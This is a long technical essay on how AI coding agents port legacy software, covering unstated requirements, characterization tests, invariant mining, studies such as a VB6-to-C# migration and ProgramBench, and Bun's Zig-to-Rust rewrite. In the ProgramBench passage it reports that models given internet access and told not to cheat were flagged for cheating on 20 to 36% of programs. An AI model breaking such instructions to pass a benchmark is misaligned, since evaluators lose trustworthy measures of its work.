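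The norms helped agents mainly with work that accompanies the code, such as writing tests and updating the changelog. He et al. gave three models 121 programming tasks. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, compliance with requirements for this kind of work rose from 33.8% to 49.2%. Compliance with norms about behaviour was already about 96% and did not clearly change with any of the models. The tasks added features to six fairly small Python projects, so they don't show how much of a program's behaviour an agent would keep while replacing all of its code. He et al. also cite a study of AGENTS.md files by Gloaguen et al., which found that agents generally follow the files' instructions but don't consistently complete more tasks as a result.

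Issue history is the record of bug reports, requests and the changes that followed. If someone had reported that an import program rejected accented names, and the report was closed after a developer escaped them, that would be strong evidence that the escaping is deliberate. An open complaint about missing refunds would suggest that dropping them is a bug.

But people report what breaks, so a property that has always worked may never appear in the tracker, even if many people rely on it. The label "won't fix" can mean that the behaviour is correct or that nobody had time. The import program in the closed report may no longer exist. RepoNorm sensibly lets old changes like these support or qualify a norm, but not establish or refute one without evidence from the current code.

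### Long-standing behaviour as evidence

The existing program is also evidence of what people want, because they have been using it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) applies this reasoning to robots. In its example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a door but forgets to tell it not to break a vase on the way. The vase is still intact, although Alice has been moving around the room for some time. If she didn't care about vases, she would probably have walked into it and broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she wants it intact.

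Shah and colleagues connect this with the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in early work on artificial intelligence. A specification has to cover what should stay the same as well as what should change. People tend to leave out what should stay the same because it is already true of the world. A request for a port is an extreme case, since almost everything the owner wants is already true of the old program.

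The algorithm works backwards from the present state, s₀. Let θ be a set of weights for how much Alice cares about each feature of the room, such as broken vases. The algorithm considers the possible histories τ that end in s₀ and adds up their probabilities:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

It then chooses the θ that makes the present state most likely. It assumes that Alice usually, but not always, picks the better action, and that she does so more reliably when more is at stake. The robot adds these inferred preferences to the instruction it received, using a weight to balance the two.

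Shah and colleagues tried this in five small simulated worlds, with hand-picked features and full knowledge of how each world worked. In four of them the robot did what Alice wanted. In one it saw two apples in a basket and went on to harvest more without being told to. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues extended the method to simulated robot bodies, where it could reproduce a specific skill from a single snapshot. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats the state of a room as a choice that people have made without announcing it. For example, an untrodden carpet on the way to a goal implies that people have deliberately walked around it.

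Applied to software, the argument is that if programmers have worked on a script for eight years and it still escapes accented letters, somebody probably wants it to. The strength of this inference depends on how likely the behaviour would have been to survive if nobody wanted it. In a well-kept program, people usually remove what they don't want. Suppose, again with invented figures, that wanted behaviour survives with probability 0.95 and unwanted behaviour with probability 0.3. A prior of 0.3 that the behaviour is wanted then rises to 0.58. In a neglected program, nearly everything survives. If unwanted behaviour survives with probability 0.9, the same prior rises only to 0.31. An agent should therefore check how often people have edited a piece of code, and not just how old it is, because eight years without an edit may mean either that everyone was satisfied or that nobody looked.

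The failure in the fifth world has a close counterpart in software. The vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken, so its survival revealed nothing about her preferences, and the robot broke it. The invoicing script's refund lines may be like that vase. If no refund has ever appeared in the order file, the owner has never had a reason to object to the way the script handles them. (When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered more routes, including some past the vase, and avoided it.)

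Other properties are there by accident. Shah and colleagues note that without knowing how an environment works, it is hard to tell which of its features people created. An agent porting code has an advantage over a household robot because it can look up how Python works. Python's `json.dumps` escapes non-ASCII characters by default, so a plain call to `json.dumps(data)` is weak evidence that anyone chose escaping. If the call includes `ensure_ascii=True`, someone wrote out the default setting, probably because it mattered to them. An accidental property can still become a requirement if another program comes to depend on it, and old code may contain business rules that exist nowhere else.

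People can also value something that nobody worked to produce. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which their method would not infer that people want. Similarly, the owner may need the export to be small enough to email, even though it has always been small only because the company has few customers.

Finally, preferences inferred from the present state usually favour leaving things as they are, but the request is for a change. Shah and colleagues added the two together and thought that later work could do better. They suggested, among other things, that the robot tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do. An agent that gave the present state too much weight would preserve the slow running time that made the owner want a port.

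### What AI developers ask for, and how models do

Companies that train these models have published general guidance on incomplete requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) uses a "chain of command" to prioritise and reconcile instructions from different sources. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it also covers underspecified instructions, especially for agents, which should fill in details themselves while carefully controlling side effects. Ways to control them include avoiding irreversible actions, keeping actions in proportion to the task and reducing bad surprises. Where the user hasn't expressed a preference, the model falls back on defaults, which OpenAI describes as its "best guess". When instructions conflict, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of those with higher authority.

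OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or what will happen to its output downstream. That information is missing in the case of the JSON export. An agent with access to the company's scheduled jobs can find some of it, but a chatbot with only the pasted script can't.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, replacing a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should behave in certain ways. The company wants Claude to apply broad principles in new situations because specific rules can work badly in circumstances nobody anticipated, or when a model follows them too rigidly. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour. Both this approach and OpenAI's rule out a purely literal reading of "make it the same". But an agent can't work out from general principles whether this particular owner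 needs her accented letters escaped.

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested how well 16 models pick up unstated requirements, using 205 simulated iPhone tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. To pass, the agent also has to switch on mono audio, so that each earbud carries the whole sound, and centre the balance, which is set far to the right. Changing the mono setting pauses the podcast, so the agent has to start it again. The user mentions none of this, but the agent can discover it by checking the settings.

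One language model simulated the phone from a written specification, and another judged whether the agent had met every requirement. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39.5%, and the weakest model passed 4.9%. Newer models have since replaced these. Among the models tested, newer versions did not always score higher, as GPT-5 passed 44.9% and GPT-5.1 only 20.5%.

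These rates don't measure how often agents miss unstated requirements in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. They also didn't let agents ask the user questions, so agents got no credit when they would sensibly have asked.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts that met some requirements and missed others, concentrating on cases where the agent could have found the missing information. The agent often acted on what it saw at the start without looking further, or changed settings without checking whether the change should be temporary or conditional. Extra reasoning time raised the pass rate of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 percentage points and didn't help the other models. An agent porting the invoicing script could likewise think about the Python for hours without learning that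 another job compares the export files.

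## Finding out what the reference actually does

Clues from the request and its setting help an agent decide which properties of a program matter, but they don't cover everything the program does. The owner may not know either, so the agent has to read the code, run it, and look at the settings and data it runs with.

### Entry points and outputs

The agent can start by listing the program's entry points (everything that can start it or change what it does). For a script, these include command-line options, input files, environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program) and the scheduled jobs that run it. For a desktop program, they also include every button and form. The agent can then list everything the program changes or sends out, such as files, database records, text on the screen, emails and the exit code (a number other programs can use to check whether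 the run succeeded).

The agent can search the source for the calls that produce each output, then work back to the conditions that control them. In the invoicing script, this leads from the invoices to the line that skips refunds. The cache file is both an output and an input, because the script writes it in one run and reads it in the next. The second run may behave differently from the first, so the agent needs to test both.

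### Characterization tests

A characterization test records what a program does now, whether or not that is right. Michael Feathers popularised the term in his 2004 book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, which gives a simple recipe. The programmer writes a test with an expected value that is surely wrong and runs it. The failure message shows the real value, and the programmer copies that into the test. If the invoicing script has a function called `invoice_total`, an agent could first write that a total of 10.125 should come out as 0. The test fails and reports 10.12, so the agent changes it to this:

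```python
def test_half_cent():
    # recorded from the old script
    assert invoice_total([10.125]) == 10.12
```

The test now documents the rounding rule, and the agent can translate it to run against the Rust port. If a recorded result looks odd, the agent should flag it so that whether to keep it can be decided later.

An agent tends to choose inputs that test what it already suspects. Recordings of real runs include inputs it wouldn't think of, such as the quantity " 12" with its leading space. The agent can rerun the old script on last year's order files. This is safer than relying on the stored invoices, because someone may have corrected those by hand or an earlier version of the script may have produced them.

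The agent should work on a copy so that no customer receives a second invoice. It should set the clock and the cache to the same state before each run, and run every case twice. If a value changes between two identical runs, the program depends on something the agent hasn't controlled, such as the time of day. Recordings can miss rare events. For example, a month of recordings can include a year-end closing only if the month is December or January.

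### Mining likely invariants

An invariant is a property that holds every time a program reaches a particular point. Recorded runs can contain thousands of values, too many to compare by eye, but a tool can search them for likely invariants. The best-known such tool is Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues introduced around 2000. It records the values of variables at chosen points, usually where each function starts and ends. It then checks a fixed list of patterns, such as "x is always the same", "x is never zero", "x is at most y" or "z is x times y", and discards every pattern that a recorded value contradicts.

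Suppose the invoicing script has a function `add_line` that receives a quantity and a price in cents and returns the amount to charge. Daikon records four calls:

| Quantity | Price | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 |
| 12 | 150 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 |

After the first call, "amount equals price" is still possible, but the second call rules it out. Four other patterns survive all four calls:

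- The amount is the quantity times the price. This is the actual rule.
- The quantity is at least 1.
- The amount is at least the price. This follows from the first two when prices are positive, and Daikon tries to leave out such redundant results.
- The quantity is smaller than the price. This is a coincidence, and an order for 300 screws at 4 cents each would remove it.

Daikon uses a probability test to filter out some coincidences. Suppose the quantities in the order file range from −2, for a refund, to 12, and none is zero. If quantities were spread evenly over those 15 whole numbers, the probability of never seeing a zero in n lines would be (14/15)ⁿ, which is 76% for 4 lines and 0.1% for 100. Daikon reports "quantity is never zero" only if this probability is below a limit, such as 1%. Real quantities aren't spread evenly, so this is a rough filter.

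Comparing invariants at two points in the program can be more useful than any single invariant. If the lowest quantity is −2 where the script reads the file and 1 where it calls `add_line`, then something between those points removes the refunds. But if the recorded files contain no refunds, the lowest quantity is 1 at both points, and the agent can't tell from the comparison that the script removes them.

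### The VB6 case study

An agent with the complete source may still miss things in it. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) used Claude Code to move 12 features of a business system from Visual Basic 6 (VB6), which Microsoft discontinued in 2008, to the newer language C#. Shopping malls have used the system for more than two decades. The features came from two of its modules, one that measures the shops' water and energy consumption (219 client organisations) and one that handles purchasing (61 client organisations).

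Alves, who maintains the old system, read the source of each feature and listed 160 rules, such as validations and calculations, and 171 database operations. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, then received the VB6 files, a template for the new project and three instruction files. It migrated each feature from a single standard prompt. It could revise its work any number of times, but nobody gave it feedback.

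To measure persistence, Alves ran the old and new versions through the same usage scenario and compared the database contents afterwards. An operation counted as equivalent if both versions stored the same values in the same tables and fields. To measure functional equivalence, he traced each listed rule through both versions. A rule counted as equivalent if the new version rejected the same inputs for the same reasons, followed the same approval steps and did the same calculations.

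| Complexity | Features | Database operations kept | Rules kept | Overall score in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 35 of 35 | 33 of 40 | 92% |
| Medium | 4 | 50 of 65 | 52 of 61 | 81% |
| High | 2 | 36 of 71 | 25 of 59 | 47% |
| All | 12 | 121 of 171 | 110 of 160 | 70% |

A second engineer, who hadn't taken part in the migration, judged the 160 rules independently and agreed with Alves on 149 of them. Most of the disagreements were about rules that the agent had only partly migrated. In one case, the agent had correctly rewritten a check that no two mobile devices share an identification number, but the code that creates and updates devices never called it.

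Of the 100 rules and operations the agent failed to carry over, it attempted only 6 and got them wrong, and it left out the other 94. Whole neighbouring functions, such as batch imports and reports, accounted for 42 of the 94, almost all in the two complex features. Another 22 were single database operations, 20 were single rules, and 10 were connections to other modules. Tests of the new code alone would have caught few of these, because the missing parts had no code to test. An agent needs a list made from the old program to notice that something is missing.

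The new version leaves out the approval step for purchase requests, the largest feature. If approval is switched on, the old program keeps a request pending until its approvers act, and it can email them. The new version saves the request as "open" and sends no email, so the request goes through without approval.

### Parameters, start-up settings and query conditions

The size of a feature didn't fully explain what the agent missed. The agent kept 67% of the rules when it ported brand management (926 lines, six rules) and 92% when it ported price negotiation (4,158 lines, twelve rules). Alves and colleagues found that the agent did well when the rules were together in the classes that represent business objects, and badly when programmers had scattered them among the events of on-screen forms.

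The agent carried over explicit validations but overlooked conditions that silently change the program's behaviour. Some of these were in optional parameters. For example, the feature that manages types of consumption has a true-or-false parameter called `NaoEnergia` ("not energy") that removes energy from the list of results, and the port lost that behaviour. The port also lost a rule in the same feature that stops users from deleting certain codes, one of which the program loads from the database into a global variable when it starts. The agent also dropped the query conditions `IdCor > 0` and `IdMarca > 0`, which kept invalid records out of the lists of colours and brands.

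This finding rests on examples. Alves and colleagues didn't label all 160 rules as explicit or implicit, so they can't say what share of either kind survived, and the biggest group of failures consisted of entire functions that weren't hidden in this way. The study also covers only one company, one model that newer ones have since surpassed, one attempt per feature and two complex features. Still, the conditions it describes are easy to search for. An agent can list every optional parameter and check which callers set it, copy out the condition of every database query, and read the event code of every form.

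The source contains only the names of settings, so the agent has to look up their values in the configuration files and the live database, preferably with read-only access. In the mall system, the code shows that a global variable protects some consumption codes from deletion, but only the database shows which ones. The values may also differ between the installations of its more than 200 clients, so a port that hard-coded one client's values could be wrong for others.

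The twelve migrations were quick and cheap enough to leave room for this extra work. Together they took 59 minutes and cost $50.29, with an average of $1.66 for a simple feature and $10.23 for a complex one. Alves and colleagues recommend that developers state important restrictions explicitly rather than leave the agent to infer them, but developers can only do this for restrictions they remember.

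### Writing the rules down before writing code

The VB6 study can't show whether the agent failed to notice the missing rules or noticed them and left them out. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) separates finding the rules from implementing them. One agent extracts the rules, a second turns them into a specification, a third writes the new code from it, and a fourth tests the result. If tests fail, the third agent tries again, up to three times.

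The specification is a "behavioural specification graph", written G = (V, E, Pre, Post, Inv). V is a set of operations, such as "validate order". E is a set of arrows between them, each labelled to show whether one operation leads to the next in sequence, on a condition, in parallel or after an error. Pre and Post give the conditions that must hold before and after each operation, and Inv gives those that must hold throughout. Each operation also lists its inputs, its outputs, what it does on errors and the rules it came from, so a reviewer can trace it back to lines of the old code.

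In one example, an old telecoms program blocks orders from suspended accounts but lets them order a disconnection. This exemption follows from the order in which the program runs its checks and isn't stated as a rule anywhere in the source, so a quick translation could easily lose it. In the graph it becomes a written condition on the "validate order" operation, where someone who knows the business can confirm or correct it.

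Ahmed and Galib tested the system on eight invented programs of 195 to 310 lines, seven from telecoms and one from banking. They listed 106 rules that a correct port should keep. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, the graphs contained an average of 92.3% of each program's listed rules, and 90.2% of the rules in the graphs matched the list. But the finished ports passed an average of only 23.0% of their tests, or 23.8% without the repair loop. So most of the loss came after extraction, when the agent wrote the new code.

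Repairs helped some ports and damaged others. For contract renewals, the pass rate went from 0 to 53.3%. For billing disputes it fell from 75.8 to 12.1%, because fixing two rules broke seven others. Stronger models did better with one plain prompt than with the four agents:

| Model | Four agents with repairs | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.0% | 12.4% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 19.6% |
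| GPT-5.3-codex | 7.8% | 16.0% |

Each average covers only eight programs, so one result can change it a lot. GPT-5.3-codex averaged 16.0% with the single prompt, and 12.5 of those points came from one program on which it scored 100%. Some of the zeros came from ports that didn't run, so they don't show which rules those ports would have kept.

Ahmed and Galib classify 64 of the 106 rules as explicit and 42 as implicit, but they don't report how many of each kind survived, so their results can't confirm the pattern in the VB6 study. The extraction rate may also be too high. GPT-4o drafted the list of correct rules before a person edited it, so a rule that language models tend to overlook could be missing from both the list and the graph. Ahmed and Galib make a better case for the graph as a record that people can inspect. If a rule is in the graph but not in the port, a reviewer can see at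 which step it was lost.

### Rebuilding a program from the outside

Sometimes nobody has the source code any more. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents can rebuild a program when they can only run it and read its user documentation. The benchmark has 200 open-source programs, from small command-line tools to the database SQLite, the video converter FFmpeg and the PHP interpreter. Agents may write the new version in any language. They have no internet access, and file permissions prevent them from reading the program's machine code.

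The hidden tests are characterization tests on a large scale. An agent with access to the original source runs the program on many inputs and records its output, its errors and the files it creates. The agent tracks which lines its tests execute and writes more tests to reach the rest. A separate check flags weak tests, such as those that look only at the exit code. Yang and colleagues discard any test that the original program doesn't pass every time, and any test that a dummy program passes. This leaves 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

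On average, the tests execute 79.7% of a program's lines. In a sample of 100 projects, the developers' own tests averaged 56.8%. But some large programs remain poorly covered. The tests execute only 46.7% of FFmpeg's lines, less than its own test suite does.

None of the nine models in the first round passed every test for any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. When Yang and colleagues gave four of the models internet access but told them not to cheat, a panel of AI judges flagged three of them for cheating on 20 to 36% of the programs. They were flagged mostly for looking up the original source, which an agent should do in an ordinary port.

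Later work has focused on the investigation before coding. *SpecFirst* (2026) makes working out a behavioural specification a separate step. *HarnessPro* (2026) gives the agent written instructions to build from the documentation and trial runs, then check the result against the original.

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, measured how much this investigation helps. They had a lead agent pass work to other agents at different stages, and scored the results by mean reward, which is not the share of programs fully rebuilt. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, a single agent with minimal instructions scored 0.52. Instructions to plan, write and verify raised that to 0.58. Adding helpers to explore the original program, while the lead wrote and checked all the code itself, raised it to about 0.64. Using helpers at every stage scored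 0.63 for twice the money.

Extra explorers kept finding new information. When Samway and colleagues increased the number of these helpers from 2 to 16, the helpers' runs of the original program rose from 15 to 109 per task, and the score rose by 2.2 points out of 100. Using more than four helpers to write or verify code brought no further improvement. The explorers could also be much cheaper models than the lead, but using cheap models to write code lowered the score. On another benchmark, which supplies the file layout and empty functions, helpers were most useful for writing code. Exploration seems to be worthwhile when the agent has to discover the behaviour for itself, and the VB6 study suggests that this can be true even when the agent has the source code.

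Complete success is still rare. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a results page from a model-testing company, gives that model 7.00%, third among 66 models. The stated margin of 1.81 points is consistent with 14 of the 200 programs passing. Scores for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, are harder to interpret. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, that model had a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, so the older Claude Opus 4.8 did the work.

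### What probing can and cannot reveal

Running a program from outside is a very good way to answer a specific question. An agent that wants to know how the invoicing script rounds 10.125, or which error message it prints for a missing file, can run the script and get the exact answer, including any quirk the documentation omits. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can discover any result their tests expect by running the same command on the original.

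But the agent has to think of the question first. Suppose a program gives special terms to one customer number in 10,000. An agent that tries 1,000 numbers at random has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing the rule. It would need about 30,000 tries for a 95% chance of finding it. Someone reading the source could find the rule in one line. Other behaviour depends on the date, on files left by earlier runs or on records that the agent's copy of the database doesn't contain. The condition `IdMarca > 0` has no visible effect unless the database holds a brand numbered zero or below.

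ProgramBench tests little of this kind of discovery. An audit found no test that used an option missing from the documentation, so an agent could get full marks without finding any undocumented options. The benchmark also doesn't test speed or memory use, which an agent can measure from outside, or the structure of the code, which the agent can't see. Ports that passed at least 75% of their tests had a median length of 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. Some of that difference may be code for cases that neither the agents nor the tests tried.

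Probing also can't show why a program does something. An agent that feeds the invoicing script a refund line can see that no refund appears on the invoice, but not whether anyone intended that. It might find the answer in a comment in the source.

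## Quirks and bugs: keep, fix or report

After reading and running a program thoroughly, an agent has a list of oddities, such as the way the invoicing script drops refund lines. It can copy each one into the port, correct it, or copy it and tell the owner. Knowing that something is a mistake isn't enough to decide, because other people's work may depend on it.

### Hyrum's law and bug-for-bug compatibility

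Hyrum's law holds that if an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviors, including its bugs, whatever the documentation promises. Until version 1.4, Bun's database client shifted dates from MySQL databases by the difference between the computer's time zone and UTC. On a computer in New York, a time stored as 12:00 came back as 16:00 in summer. A program that subtracted four hours to compensate would show 08:00 after the fix. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner, ciro and colleagues, 2026) tells users to remove any such correction.

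The law is about large numbers of users. A script with one owner and two readers has far fewer dependents than Bun, and an agent may be able to find most of them.

A replacement is bug-for-bug compatible if it reproduces the original's faults as well as its intended behaviour. Microsoft Excel, for example, wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year. Microsoft copied the mistake from Lotus 1-2-3, an older spreadsheet, so that both programs would number dates the same way.

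A replacement that looks compatible can still break the scripts that rely on it. Ubuntu 25.10, released in October 2025, replaced many of the GNU project's C utilities, including `date`, with a Rust rewrite. The command `date -r file` should print the time at which a file last changed, but the Rust version accepted the option, ignored it and printed the current time. Rainer-Harbach (2025), in *Rust coreutils "date -r file" returns a wrong date*, explained that this stopped automatic upgrades. A daily script checks the date of a marker file to see whether the last upgrade is old enough to need another. The marker always seemed new, so the upgrades never ran. Some backup scripts skipped their backups for the same reason. According to Ubuntu, the fault affected some desktops, servers, cloud machines and container images.

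A reader of the Linux news site LWN traced the cause in *Comments on "Date bug affects Ubuntu 25.10 automatic updates"* (2025). The code that reads `date`'s options recognised `-r`, but no code acted on it. The Rust project added the missing code in mid-September, after Ubuntu had taken its copy. A user reported the fault on 16 October, and a week passed before anyone connected it with security updates. The reader thought people would have caught it much sooner if `date` had rejected the option.

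The scripts relied on a documented feature, not a bug, so the problem was an unfinished port. A later report describes a case closer to Hyrum's law. GNU `date` accepts options after the output format, but version 0.6.0 of the Rust `date` did not. Ubuntu's bug report *date: gnu date allows options after format* lists three other affected packages, including the debugging tool strace.

### When the program is its own specification

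*A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates* (Shen and Bazzi, 2015) examines how to replace a running program while its users carry on as before. Its basic rule is that the new version must accept every input the old one accepted and give the same output. Written specifications are usually missing, so in practice "the program is its own specification", and people have to infer what it should do from what it does.

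A bug makes that evidence unreliable, because the program's behaviour then reflects the mistake as well as the intention, and an agent can't tell the two apart from the output. An agent that watches the invoicing script can infer the rules "round half to even" and "never invoice a refund" equally well, though one may be intended and the other a bug.

Shen and Bazzi allow two kinds of fix despite this. The new program may give the correct answer where the old one crashed or hung, as long as it introduces no new kinds of output. It may also stop where the old one carried on after an error and produced wrong output. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, met a fault of the first kind in the old Bun. After Prisma paused and resumed a machine, Bun kept counting dead database connections as live, and new queries hung forever. Users are unlikely to have relied on that behaviour.

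These exceptions cover only some of the fixes that programmers make. Shen and Bazzi studied years of changes to three widely used server programs, and 32% of the changed functions contained at least one change they could classify as compatible. Most of the rest were bug fixes that depended on the particular program's logic. Even the compatible changes come with assumptions. Enlarging a counter so that it no longer overflows is safe only if nobody uses the overflow on purpose. The theory therefore deals fairly well with crashes, but an error such as a wrong invoice total still requires someone who knows the business.

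### Why Bun's port was mechanical

Bun's move from Zig to Rust in 2026 is a useful test of these ideas because the team wanted to keep the program's behaviour while removing a class of bugs. Many of the bugs were memory errors, such as using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice or forgetting to free it. Sumner considered preventing them with stricter coding rules and custom Zig types that track what is using each piece of memory, but those types would have been awkward to use and guaranteed less than Rust does. Ordinary Rust frees memory automatically when the program has finished with it, and the compiler rejects code that uses it afterwards.

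Sumner thought a mechanical port was the least risky route, translating file by file and changing as little behaviour as possible. The team could then check the new code with the existing tests, which are written in TypeScript, a language Bun runs, and so work whatever language Bun itself is written in. The new code looks transpiled, which suited a team that already knew the Zig code. Sumner also ported everything at once, because an incremental port needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts.

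Preparation began with about three hours of discussion with Claude, which produced a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. A second document recorded how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust, two others looked only for faults, and another applied their corrections. None of the code worked at first, and one stage involved about 16,000 compiler errors. When the port first ran on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, the number was down to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after checking that the tests were really running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. On Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million separate checks.

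Although the port was meant to change nothing, it fixed 128 old bugs besides introducing the 19 regressions. Some leaks disappeared because Rust cleans up memory even when a function exits early with an error. Others took separate work, including better tools for finding leaks, and Sumner doesn't say how many of the 128 belong to each group. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a developer's analysis drafted with two AI models, similarly argues that Bun's gains in speed and size can't be credited to Rust alone, because so much changed at once, including the build tools' settings.

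### Three regressions, step by step

**The vanished side effect.** The assertion that broke hot reloading in Bun did two jobs in one line. It added a file to the list of files to reload, and it checked that the file had landed in the expected position. Simplified, the faulty Rust and a safe version look like this:

```rust
// The release build removes the whole line
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file)? == expected);

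// The release build removes only the check
let position = graph.insert_stale(file)?;
debug_assert!(position == expected);
```

Zig did both jobs in every build because it evaluates a function's arguments before calling the function. Affected users of the Rust version saw an error about a missing property, which gave little hint of the cause.

UTF-16 stores text in units of two bytes, so a damaged or truncated file may have a byte left over. Bun's Zig code divided the number of bytes by two and rounded down, so it read nine bytes as four units and ignored the ninth. The agents replaced this with a Rust library function that does the same conversion but panics if the number of bytes is odd. A panic stops the whole process, so a call that used to return text now crashed the program. The team went back to ignoring the odd byte. A server shouldn't crash because a visitor uploaded a bad file,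 even if damaged text arguably deserves an error.

**The inherited off-by-one.** Bun stores long file names in a list, and when the list is full it adds overflow blocks. The placeholder size that the agents left in the Rust, 64 names per block instead of 2,048, came with a comment promising to replace it later. It cut the maximum from about 8.4 million names to 270,272, which matches a main list of 8,192 and 4,095 blocks of 64:

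8,192 + 4,095 × 64 = 270,272

The mistake the agents copied from the Zig code was at the end of the list of blocks, where the code used a position one past the last valid one. With the larger blocks, a project would have needed millions of file names to reach that point. On macOS and Linux, the team had compiled the Zig code without bounds checks (checks that a position lies inside its list), so the old program would have written over whatever came next in memory. Rust keeps these checks, so the new program stopped instead.

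The agents copied this bug faithfully, but it behaved differently in the port because its effects depended on the block size and the compiler's settings. An agent that decides to keep a bug therefore has to check what the bug does in the port as well as whether the code matches.

A fourth regression was harmless but visible. Bun marks colours in its messages with tags such as `<r>`. The Zig version processed these tags before inserting package names. The first Rust version processed them afterwards, so it misread part of a link as a tag and printed the package oxfmt as "oxfmtr". AkitaOnRails points out that Zig processed the tags during compilation, which guaranteed the right order, and that the translation lost this guarantee.

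### Kelley's objection to the tests

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, doubted that a test suite could justify merging a million lines of new code. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) pointed out that the same tests had failed to catch the Zig bugs Sumner was complaining about, and asked, "What happened to the test suite being sufficient to catch everything?" Both men have a stake in the argument. Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model that did the port, and Bun donated $60,000 a year to Kelley's foundation until the relationship ended.

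Kelley's post also charged that Bun's team had never fuzzed its Zig code, meaning run it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. Sumner replied on Hacker News with a link to evidence that it had. Sumner's original account partly answers the objection about tests. In it, Sumner doesn't claim that the tests catch everything, and also relies on the two reviewers for each change and on having personally read much of the code. Kelley calls the code "unreviewed", presumably because Claude did most of the reviewing.

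Kelley is right that the old bugs reveal gaps in the tests, and a port can go wrong in the same gaps, as it did with the 19 regressions. But many of the old bugs were memory errors that appeared only with unusual timing, and Rust's compiler is good at preventing these. About 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked `unsafe`, where programmers have to guarantee some of the memory safety themselves. Together, the compiler and the tests cover more than the tests did before. Both can still miss a line that is valid Rust but means something different from the Zig, which is how most of the regressions arose.

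Gergely concludes in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that a port like this needs an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knows the code very well. The owner of the invoicing script probably has neither.

### Three positions

Some programmers would copy every behaviour first and correct faults later. This makes the port much easier to check, because any difference from the old program is a mistake in the port. If the agent corrects faults while porting, the old program's answers can't be used to check the corrected behaviour, and somebody has to decide separately what the right answers are. Later corrections can also be released one at a time, each with an explanation and a way to undo it.

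Bun followed only part of this plan. The team ported first, but version 1.4, the first release in Rust, also contained dozens of deliberate changes, so users received both at once. Sumner and colleagues often explained how to restore the old behaviour. For example, scheduled jobs now follow local time, but a setting returns them to UTC. *Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a post on the Japanese blog エンジニアノート, describes four things that broke in one developer's projects after the upgrade. A settings file without quotation marks stopped Bun from starting. Less visibly, a command that used to return all the waiting data now returned only the first piece, so a program that called it once lost the rest. Users who run into such problems can't easily tell whether the cause is a deliberate change or a porting mistake.

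The opposite view is that an agent should fix evident faults during the port. It is already reading every line, and once the port works, other tasks tend to take priority over fixing them. Copying a fault can take real effort, and the copy may do more damage than the original did, as with Bun's file names. Sometimes the faults are the reason for the port. But an agent can misjudge which faults are evident. The dropped refunds may look like an obvious bug to it, and "fixing" them could credit customers twice. Unrequested fixes also make a port harder to check against the reference. Some C-to-Rust translations have followed a bug fix instead of the C they were given, so they differ from the reference even where the new behaviour is better.

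An agent can also keep behaviour by default but report whatever looks wrong. The owner can then check the port against the old program, and also learns about problems that may have gone unnoticed for years. The rules for the Bun port included something similar on a small scale. As Gergely describes, agents had to leave a comment beginning "PORT NOTE" where they had rearranged the code to satisfy Rust's compiler, so that people comparing the two versions wouldn't be confused. Reporting only helps if someone reads the report. An owner who receives an unsorted list of 200 oddities may read none of them, and the faults stay in place until she does.

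### A security hole, a wrong tax total and an odd message

Suppose an agent is porting a server that asks connecting programs for a certificate, a digital proof of identity, but lets them in even if the certificate is invalid. Copying this behaviour would mean knowingly building a security hole into the new program. The best argument for copying it is that a legitimate customer with an expired certificate would otherwise lose access on the day of the switch. Reporting the fault without fixing it would leave the new server insecure until someone reads the report. In this case, the agent should fix the fault and provide a setting that restores the old behaviour.

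Sumner and colleagues changed an insecure default in Bun 1.4. Previously, a server that requested certificates passed unverified connections to the application, marked as unauthorised, and the application had to refuse them. The new version refuses them by default, and developers can change that with one line. An agent porting such a server should also tell the owner immediately and privately, because the old program is still running with the same security flaw.

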